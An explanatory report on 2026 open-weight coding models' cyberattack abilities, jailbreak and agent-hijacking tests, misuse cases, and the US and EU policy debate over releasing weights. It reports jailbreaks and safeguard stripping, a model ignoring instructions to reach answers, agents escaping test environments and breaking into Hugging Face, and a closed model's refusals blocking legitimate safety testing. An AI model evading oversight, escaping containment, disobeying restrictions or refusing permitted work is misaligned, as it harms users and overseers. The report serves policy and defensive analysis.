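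AISI warned in July that it could not predict from its figures whether open-weight models would repeat the large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. Open-weight models soon repeated much of it. Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic wrote in September that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, could build complete exploits without human help. In November, AISI found that Kimi K3.1 Pro performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5.

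### When open-weight models refuse

Whether a model helps depends heavily on how somebody asks. CAISI wrote 30 clearly malicious requests for help with attacks, and GLM-5.2 refused most of them, even when CAISI added the most effective of 30 publicly known jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusals). The jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed.

CAISI then gave GLM-5.2 ten exploit-development tasks from ExploitBench, which do not mention a malicious purpose. The model had up to 300 messages for each task and never refused.

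It is hard to train a model to refuse attackers who ask for exploits without also refusing defenders. Defenders write exploits too, for example to show that a flaw is serious enough to fix quickly, so the same request can come from either side. The developer of a closed model can look at who the customer is and what else they have asked for, but a downloaded model has only the conversation to go on, and the user can write whatever they like there.

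CAISI tested GLM-5.2 with its refusals intact, so the refusal rate applies only to the unmodified model. A determined attacker would modify it to remove the refusals.

SaferAI, a non-profit, found a similar contrast between an open-weight model and a closed one. GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's tasks in offensive security or in biology with both peaceful and harmful uses, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the security benchmark. These results are compatible with CAISI's finding about openly malicious questions, because capability-test tasks normally look like technical exercises. They also show that strict refusals can block legitimate work, since Claude's refusals stopped safety researchers from completing a test.

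Closed models don't always resist attacks better. The Next Web reports that the non-profit Far.ai found hundreds of jailbreaks in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro that worked across many kinds of request. xAI and Google can at least fix these weaknesses for all users.

Newer open-weight models have done no better than GLM-5.2. In Anthropic's simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time and never worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and designed the tests, so there is reason for some caution about the exact percentages, but other testers had the same experience. GLM-5.3 refused none of Irregular's tasks, and Kimi K3 attempted every task in the British and American tests. DeepSeek V4 Pro sometimes refused AISI's narrow tasks but complied when asked again a few times.

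### Resistance to hijacking

An agent can also endanger its own user. In agent hijacking, an outsider hides instructions in something the agent will read, such as an email, hoping the agent will follow them instead of the user's. A coding agent faces this risk whenever it reads a bug report or documentation from a stranger.

CAISI tried 31 publicly known attacks on GLM-5.2 in a simulated office with email, calendar and documents, and none worked. It then used an automated system to search for attacks suited to each model. GLM-5.2 resisted these for longer than the other open-weight models but not as long as the American closed models. The search covered only one type of attack, and none of the scenarios involved a software project, so the results are only indirect evidence about coding agents.

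Someone who runs an open-weight model for honest work has a reason to keep its resistance to hijacking, whereas an attacker may want to remove its refusals. Most private copies will therefore probably stay resistant to hijacking, though careless fine-tuning could weaken this protection.

Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that, in a separate test, GLM-5.3 repeatedly reproduced code from memory to reach the right answer, although Irregular had told it not to. Irregular advises companies to test how reliably such a model obeys restrictions before giving it wider access.

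### From simulations to real software

A simulated network is easier to attack than a well-run real one. The Last Ones has no human defenders or security software, and its designers built in a path to the goal. An agent also faces no penalty for setting off an alarm. This helps cheap models most, because they can fail repeatedly before succeeding, whereas a single failed attempt might alert a real company. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that Kimi K3 could autonomously attack small, weakly defended company systems if someone directed it to and gave it initial access.

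Irregular based its 13 scenarios on real incidents, but they also take place in simulated networks. GLM-5.3 completed three of them at least once, the best result Irregular has recorded for an open-weight model. A model that completes a scenario once in many attempts gets the same credit as one that completes it every time, so the result doesn't show how often GLM-5.3 succeeds.

Models' memory of their training data can also inflate the results. Irregular planted flaws in well-known open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined, the model had used its memory of the original code, which could reveal what had changed. Sometimes this gave it an early clue, and sometimes it only confirmed what the model had already found. Pogorelec notes that closed models also do this. Blocking internet access doesn't prevent it, because the model has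 already learned the code in training.

Epoch AI avoided most of this problem by using fixes that were newer than the model. Mozilla publishes fixes to Firefox's code before the updated version reaches users, and an attacker can study them to learn about the flaws. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave GLM-5.3 only the information available when each version of Firefox came out. In an offline copy of a realistic set-up, the model compromised all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing and took less than two days.

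The $1,000 excludes preparation. The researchers spent more than $100,000 on Firefox in total, including early experiments and building the test environment, although a later attacker might not have to repeat all of that work. They spent a similar amount on Google's Chrome without achieving a successful attack. The most recent Firefox attacks also depended on a second, unpublished flaw, which the researchers reported and Mozilla fixed on 27 October.

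No host, including Z.ai's own service, blocked the use of GLM-5.3 for the Firefox work, although hosts could have monitored it. The researchers had described the work as a security exercise, but their actions otherwise looked the same as a real attacker's.

These experiments show that a model can produce a working attack on current software, but they don't measure how many criminals would use the model or how much more damage they would do than with the tools they already have. Defenders can use the same model to find flaws before attackers do. Z.ai says trials with universities and security companies uncovered 2,436 confirmed flaws in 269 software projects.

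### Known misuse

The best-documented cases of people misusing AI agents for attacks involve closed models. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe points to two that Anthropic described in 2025. In one, a criminal used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand ransoms. In the other, a group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state used Claude Code for espionage against about 30 targets and succeeded against a few. Anthropic banned the accounts involved.

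Comparable reports about open-weight agents are hard to find. In July 2025, Ukraine's computer emergency response team described a more limited case, in which malware used Alibaba's open-weight Qwen2.5-Coder-32B to write commands for infected computers. The team linked the malware to the Russian group APT28. The malware used the model for particular tasks rather than to run a whole attack, and it accessed the model through Hugging Face's online service, where the host could in principle have noticed the misuse.

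Anthropic discovered its cases because the requests passed through its service. If an attacker runs a downloaded model, the victim may find traces of the break-in but will seldom learn which model wrote the code, or whether a model was involved at all. Public reports will therefore undercount attacks that use downloaded models by an unknown amount, so the longer list for closed models doesn't mean that attackers prefer them.

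Saxe expects that private use to matter a great deal. He argues that criminal groups could run teams of agents through every stage of an attack with no company watching. The 2025 cases partly support him, since Anthropic's monitoring ended those campaigns and an attacker using GLM-5.2 would not face such monitoring. But the cases also show that criminals could already do a lot with a closed model before anyone noticed.

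Some recent break-ins had no human attacker. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a security test and broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself. *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) links this to similar incidents that Anthropic and independent researchers disclosed, including one in which Kimi K3 escaped from a test environment.

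## The arguments over releasing strong coding models

In July 2026, the Trump administration considered barring Chinese open-weight models from the American market, then dropped the idea after technology companies objected. The wider argument is about whether anyone should publish the weights of a strong coding model. It depends on two things nobody has measured well: how much harm publication adds to what attackers could do anyway, and how much defenders can fix in the months before open-weight models catch up with the best closed ones.

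### The case for release

Mozilla bases its case on ownership. Its chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, describes a New Zealand broadcaster that built speech models for the Māori language, which has almost no commercial market, and East African farmers who diagnose sick cassava plants on a phone with no signal. "None of them asked permission, and none of them could have rented this," he writes. These models are small and specialised, unlike an agent that can rewrite Git. But the reasoning also applies to a programmer whose language interests no large AI developer, or a company whose supplier might cut it off.

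Other supporters stress competition. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter dated 24 July, compares open weights to the open-source software of the 1980s, whose pioneers rejected the belief that software would advance only under tight company control. The letter eventually had 235 signatories, including Nvidia, Amazon and OpenAI, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026). David Sacks called the leading closed developers "already a duopoly in terms of AI model revenue" in a post quoted in Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026). If two companies take most of the revenue, they also set most of the prices and decide which customers and kinds of work to refuse.

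Many of the signatories would gain from more open models. Nvidia sells the chips people need to run them, and Microsoft rents out computers that can run them. Anthropic, which sells only closed models, was notably absent, as Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) points out. OpenAI's signature is more surprising, because most of its income also comes from closed models.

The letter's signatories also make a safety argument, writing in a passage Willison quotes that "Relying solely on closed models is not inherently safe", because outsiders can break into them or misuse them. The copy Nvidia published lists CrowdStrike among the first signatories, so at least one large security company thinks the benefits outweigh the risks.

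Independent researchers also need the weights for some of their work. AISI, which warns about the dangers of release, says that some types of safety research are impossible without them, including some of its own Model Transparency team's work. Open weights also let defenders search their unpublished code for flaws without sending it to anyone, and ask for a working exploit without a provider's filter blocking the request. Hugging Face, for example, used GLM-5.2 to defend itself in July.

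### The case for restraint

AISI says that publishing a model with dangerous abilities creates "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". A developer can offer a model as a closed service first and publish the weights later, as Moonshot AI did with Kimi K3.1 Pro, but cannot withdraw them once they are published. If nobody is sure how dangerous a model is, waiting lets the developer decide later, though users lose whatever they would have done with the weights in the meantime.

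Trained refusals offer little protection once a model's weights are released. The November report by the House Homeland Security Committee and the House's China committee estimated that stripping the safeguards from GLM-5.3 would cost a few thousand dollars in computing. A criminal group that demands ransoms from companies could easily afford that.

The committees also describe a possible case of misuse. Over a few days in late September and early October, someone broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions. According to public reports cited by the committees, the attacker used an open-source hacking tool developed in China and powered by a DeepSeek model. This is more serious than the malware that Ukraine reported in 2025, but it is an argument against publishing weights only if the attacker ran a downloaded copy or used a host that DeepSeek doesn't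 control. If the requests went through DeepSeek's own service, the attacker could have done the same with a closed model whose owner wasn't monitoring its use.

Strong coding models may also speed up AI research, since much of that research consists of writing code and running experiments. Developers already use open-weight models to generate training tasks for other models, and train other models on their outputs. Hedlin, who works on ways to make open-weight models safer, hopes that the United States and China will eventually cooperate on pacing new models. A government that wanted to slow AI research could order the provider of a closed model to block such work, but it couldn't block the work on private copies of an open-weight model.

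The second danger, faster research, depends more on who has the model. Building a leading model takes a huge amount of computing power as well as good code, and downloading a model doesn't provide that computing power. A small group can use GLM-5.3 and a stolen password to attack a company, but it can't train the next Kimi model. Faster research is therefore a concern mainly with well-funded developers and governments, most of which have strong models of their own.

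Some supporters of restraint want safety reviews rather than a ban. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory government safety reviews of open and closed models alike, according to *硅谷被告知，中国开放权重模型将无需接受美方安全测试* (2026), a summary of a Bloomberg story by the Chinese news site 观察者网. Developers could still publish models that passed. Almost the whole American technology industry opposed the proposal. Anthropic would benefit if reviews delayed its cheaper rivals, though its own models would have to pass them too.

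### The marginal-risk argument

The usual defence of release accepts that people will misuse open-weight models and asks how much difference that makes. It runs as follows:

1. Publishing a model is responsible only for harm that would not have happened otherwise.
2. Attackers already have closed models, older open-weight models and ordinary hacking tools.
3. With these, they can do almost everything that the new model would let them do.
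4. Publishing the new model therefore adds little harm.
5. Publishing it brings large benefits, so the developer should be free to do it.

In their 2024 paper *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argued that open models should be judged by their added risk. They found too little research to say how large that risk was for most kinds of misuse.

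The first two premises are hard to dispute. Criminals and spies used Claude Code for serious attacks in 2025, so attackers don't need downloaded weights. The argument rests on the third premise, whose truth depends on the model and the date. In June it was probably true of GLM-5.2, which completed none of ExploitBench's 41 attacks. It is much more doubtful for GLM-5.3, which can build complete exploits.

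The comparison must also be with what an attacker can get from a closed model while its safeguards are on. If the closed model would refuse to help, publishing an equally capable open-weight model can add a lot to what attackers can do. It would add less if attackers could get what they wanted from a closed model with weaker safeguards, and Far.ai's results for Grok and Gemini suggest that some could.

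Comparing each release only with the previous open-weight model makes the third premise too easy to defend, because no single developer is then responsible for the total increase. Kimi K3 scored about eight points higher than GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench, and Kimi K3's developer could call that a minor addition. By Z.ai's figures, GLM-5.3 then scored 22 points higher than Kimi K3. The two releases together raised the best open-weight score from 24% to 54% in about two months.

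A similar problem arises when a developer reasons that a rival will soon publish an equally strong model. If the developer is right, publishing first adds only the harm done in the weeks or months before the rival's release. But the rival can reason the same way, so every developer might publish because it expects the others to, even if all of them would have preferred to wait.

The fifth premise needs the same test as the third. An argument that counts only the harm added by publishing a model should treat benefits the same way, and customers of closed services already get most of what a coding agent can do. Publishing adds control, customisation and research access. Lower cost is a weaker reason to publish, since some closed models now do equally good work for less money. These three benefits are considerable, and Cursor built a business partly on them, but they are smaller than the total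 value of what people do with open-weight models.

### Does a lag of some months give defenders time?

The best-known reason for tolerating release is that open-weight models lag behind the strongest closed models. AISI describes this lag as preparation time. Defenders with access to those closed models can use them to find and fix flaws before anyone can download a model that finds the same flaws.

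To protect computers from a software flaw, somebody has to find the flaw and write a fix, and then the owners of affected computers have to install it. AI has made finding flaws and writing fixes much faster, but installing them can be slow. A browser may update itself overnight, while a hospital scanner or factory controller may run old software for years.

Suppose that half of the computers still lacking a fix get it every *h* months. After a lag of *L* months, the share still exposed is

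exposed share = 2^(−L ÷ h)

The table applies this to both ends of AISI's July estimate, four and seven months. The values of *h* are invented to show how the answer depends on them.

| Time for half the exposed computers to get the fix | Still exposed after 4 months | Still exposed after 7 months | Gain from the extra 3 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 6% | 1% | 5 points |
| 3 months | 40% | 20% | 20 points |
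| 24 months | 89% | 82% | 7 points |

Waiting three more months to release the open-weight model helps most in the middle row. When owners install fixes quickly, nearly everyone is safe before the model arrives anyway, and when they install them very slowly, most computers remain exposed despite the wait.

Anyone who relies on the lag to justify release therefore has to show that the computers that matter most, such as those in banks and power companies, are close to the first row. Anyone who wants developers to delay has to show that many important computers are in the middle row. Equipment that never gets updated is a reason to keep the weights private for years rather than a few months. Keeping them private that long is possible only if every capable developer does the same.

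Published fixes complicate both positions. The Firefox experiments with GLM-5.3 showed that an attacker with a current open-weight model can start from a published fix instead of having to discover the flaw. Defenders therefore have days to get the fix installed, however far ahead the best closed model is. If defenders use closed models to find and fix many more flaws, they also give attackers more fixes to study, which helps attackers unless users install the updates almost at once.

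Preparation time also helps only people who can get the closed model. Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to trusted security teams, so a volunteer who maintains a widely used library may have had nothing comparable until Z.ai published GLM-5.3. Giving more defenders early access to the best closed models would make the lag more useful, but it would also weaken one argument for release, because fewer defenders would depend on open weights.

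The House committees write that nobody can still assume Chinese models are safely six months behind in cybersecurity. Their example is GLM-5.3, which matched an American model that had been judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier. That gap is within AISI's range, so the example doesn't show that the lag is disappearing, only that it allows little time. AISI draws a similar conclusion and repeats the advice of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre that organisations should improve their basic security now and use AI in their defences.

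### Would American restrictions leave the field to China?

Most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese. If the United States stopped its developers from publishing weights, an attacker could still download GLM-5.3, and honest companies that wanted to run or train their own model would have to use a Chinese one. Hedlin calls an American ban "a big mistake" for this reason and fears that China would spread more dangerous models around the world.

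The objection is strong against a ban on American models that are weaker than the Chinese ones. Amazon's Ergo, for example, is about three months further behind the leading closed models than Kimi K3.1 Pro is, so publishing it probably gave attackers nothing new. The objection does not justify publishing a model much stronger than anything China has released. If Anthropic published the weights of Claude Fable 5.2, the lag between open and closed models would disappear within a day, and defenders would lose whatever preparation time they had.

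Even where the objection holds, it is an argument for safer open models and doesn't justify every release. Hedlin takes this view himself. He thinks American researchers are best placed to develop ways of removing dangerous abilities from a model, or of adding guardrails that users can't easily strip out, because the country leads in safety research and has an estimated 75% of the world's computing capacity. He proposes that the US government:

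- promise to pay developers that deliver open-weight models meeting set standards of performance and safety, with total funding in the tens of billions of dollars
- prefer secure American open-weight models over closed ones in agencies that benefit from customising and hosting their own

He also wants the leading closed developers to sell distillation rights, so that American open-weight developers can legally train on their models' output.

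A safer American model would give honest users an alternative but would do little to stop attackers, who can choose the most useful model from any country. It would reduce misuse only if Chinese developers adopted the same methods. Hedlin hopes they would, and compares this to the nuclear safety technology that the United States shared with the Soviet Union. He adds that the two governments would find it easier to agree on rules if both had strong open-weight models to regulate. If only China had any, American proposals might look like an attempt to hold back China's industry.

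It is also uncertain whether an open-weight model can be both safe and excellent at programming, because finding a bug and exploiting it draw on many of the same skills. Kimi K3's weakness at exploits is mildly encouraging, because it suggests that a model can be good at finding bugs without being good at exploiting them. But Z.ai gave GLM-5.3 much of its exploit ability through later training, and anyone with the weights of a safe model could try to do the same.

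The House committees mention reports that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models. If it did, an American decision to publish or withhold its own models would matter much more.

### What the United States has done

In June 2026, President Trump signed an order setting up a voluntary government review of advanced models before release. Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 the following month, and officials began to discuss stronger measures. These were meant to prevent a crippling cyberattack and keep America's lead in AI, according to Fortune (2026). The Decoder, summarising a New York Times investigation, reports that officials discussed sanctions, a trade blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with the Chinese developers. Just Security, a law and policy site, adds a declaration of national emergency that would have restricted commercial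 transactions involving Chinese models.

After protests from Silicon Valley, the administration turned to making American models more competitive. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that more American open-source AI was the key to countering China (Revell, 2026, *Bessent says US needs more open-source AI models to compete with China*). In late November the United States still had no general ban, and the table shows what it had instead.

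| Measure | What it does or would do | Latest known status (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| White House review | Voluntary testing of advanced models before release | Open-weight models exempt, August |
| Open-Source AI Leadership Act | Promotes American open models and assesses foreign ones | Passed a House subcommittee, 1 September |
| China FIREWALL Act | Bars federal agencies from Chinese models and software built on them | Introduced in the House, 1 October |
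| Senate defence bill, section 1651 | Bars the Defense Department from Chinese models and their derivatives | Proposed, October |
| Disclosure plan | Makes companies state publicly that they use Chinese models | Under discussion, November |

The exemption in the first row is odd because the government asks to test closed models, which their developers can repair or withdraw later, but not open-weight models, which nobody can recall. One explanation is that the scheme relies on developers cooperating. The lobbyist Joseph Hoefer says in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) that it "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen". This explains the exemption better for Chinese developers than for American ones. *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that officials told companies in August that they might still extend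 the scheme to open-weight models.

The Open-Source AI Leadership Act would direct the Commerce Department to identify and help remove barriers to adopting American open models. The department would also have to publish assessments of leading models from foreign adversaries, covering data risks, censorship and safeguards against misuse, and compare their cost and performance with those of American models (Office of Rep. Gabe Evans, *Rep. Gabe Evans’ Open-Source AI Leadership Act Passes Energy & Commerce Subcommittee*, 2026). The bill would not restrict anyone's use of a model. China's state-run Global Times called the bill a sign of "deep-seated anxiety" in Washington (*Geopolitics can't give US the AI open-source ecosystem it seeks*, 2026).

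The two procurement measures would also cover American products built on Chinese models. Zhou explains that the Senate's section 1651 applies to models substantially derived from restricted ones by fine-tuning, distillation or merging. The restricted developers include Moonshot AI, Alibaba and Z.ai, which the bill calls Zhipu AI. Cursor's Composer 2.5 and Cognition's SWE-2 would probably count, because both companies started from Moonshot's Kimi. SERA-32B might also count, because an American non-profit trained it from an Alibaba model with a Z.ai model as its teacher.

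The scope of such a rule is hard to define. Atlantic Council writers, arguing against a general ban, ask what would happen to a Chinese model that an American start-up improves and someone later hosts in Europe. Distillation adds to the difficulty, because a researcher can train an American model on trajectories generated with GLM-4.6, and the new model's weights may contain nothing that identifies GLM-4.6 as the source.

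The disclosure plan would discourage companies from using Chinese models through embarrassment rather than a ban. Companies such as Airbnb, whose customer-service agent runs on Alibaba's Qwen, would have to disclose this on their websites. *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), a Reuters story published by AsiaOne, cites three people who described the plan, but Reuters could not establish whether it was gaining support. The government might also have its own use to disclose, since Reuters had found in September that a federal website was using an Alibaba model to search proposed regulations.

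### What the House committees found and recommended

The committees investigated Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes Cursor, for seven months. Apart from their finding on distillation, they concluded that:

- American companies already use Chinese open-weight models widely, and much of that use is hard to track.
- Companies choose these models for their price, ease of customisation and near-leading performance, and no American open-weight model competes on both price and performance.
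- China deliberately uses open weights to make other countries dependent on it, and its developers have begun to charge for that dependence.
- The risks are growing, and ordinary tests may not detect some differences in how Chinese models behave.

The second finding fits Cursor's choice of Kimi K2.5 as the base for Composer 2. In the third finding, the committees attribute an intention to many separate companies, but they do quote Chinese state bodies. The State Council called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", and researchers at a state academy described combining cheap exports with ties that keep customers.

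The report makes 12 recommendations, and *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists the main ones. The committees want an American programme to build open-weight models, regular testing of Chinese models, and a standard for recording where a model came from. They also propose an "AI bill of materials", which would list the AI components inside a product. Their strongest proposal is to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure.

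The committees compare Chinese models to network equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which Congress later set up a $5 billion programme to remove. They argue that a model is harder to trace than a radio on a tower, because anyone can adapt it, rename it and build it into another product. They are right about tracing, but a model is often easier to replace than a radio, because many harnesses let a programmer switch models from a menu. Cursor would have more trouble, because it would have to repeat months of training on a new base model.

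### Security reasons and commercial ones

The American debate mixes worries about attacks and sales, and a measure that helps with one may not help with the other. The table covers a hypothetical rule barring American companies from using Chinese models.

| Concern | Kind | Would the rule help? |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers use a downloaded model | Security | Hardly, because they could still download it |
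| The model writes unsafe code or has a hidden trigger | Security | Yes |
| Private data reaches a Chinese company | Security | Only where companies use a Chinese service |
| Customers become dependent and prices rise | Commercial | Yes, but many would pay more from the start |
| American developers lose sales | Commercial | Yes |

The first row matters most for strong coding models, but the rule would have the least effect there. Restricting what an American bank may install would not stop a hacker in another country. A ban would also take the models away from American defenders who want to run them privately.

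Airbnb answered the third concern when it told Reuters that it uses only a few Chinese models, all through approved American providers that keep its data separate. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House's China committee, replied that risks remain even when a company runs a model on its own machines. He is right if the model is faulty or has been tampered with. That is a reason to test the model and review the code it writes, as a careful company would with any agent. In CAISI's hijacking tests, GLM-5.2 was less resistant than the American closed models.

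The commercial argument is about future prices. "What begins as cheap to adopt can become costly to depend on," the committees write, pointing to new licences that require large commercial users to negotiate. They say that leading Chinese developers are bearing heavy losses with help from state funds and subsidised computing, which suggests that today's prices may not last. But the permanence of a release, which worries security officials, also protects customers from price rises on a version they have downloaded under a permissive licence, so they depend on the developer only for better versions.

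Dependence can also become a security problem if a rival government might withhold updates that hospitals or power companies rely on. That would justify limits in critical infrastructure, as the committees propose, but it is a poor reason to stop a small software company from using Kimi to fix bugs.

### How the EU AI Act treats open models

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates open models without banning their release. Developers of general-purpose models must have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of their training data. Unless they publish the weights under a free and open-source licence, they must also keep technical documentation for regulators and give information to companies that build on the model.

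The exemption ends where the Act considers a model to pose a systemic risk, which it presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per active parameter for every token of training data. Kimi K3 has 104 billion active parameters, so it would cross the line at about 16 trillion tokens:

6 × 104 billion × 16 trillion ≈ 10²⁵

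Kimi K3 is probably over the limit, since Moonshot AI trained the much smaller Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens. K3's licence might not count as free and open-source in any case, because it requires large hosts to negotiate a separate agreement.

Developers of systemic-risk models have to test them, reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents, whether the weights are open or closed. These duties are harder to meet once the weights are published, since a developer may never hear about an incident involving a private copy. The Act also lets the European Commission order a developer to withdraw or recall a model. The developer of a closed model can comply by switching off the service, but the developer of an open-weight model can do little more than take down its own download page.
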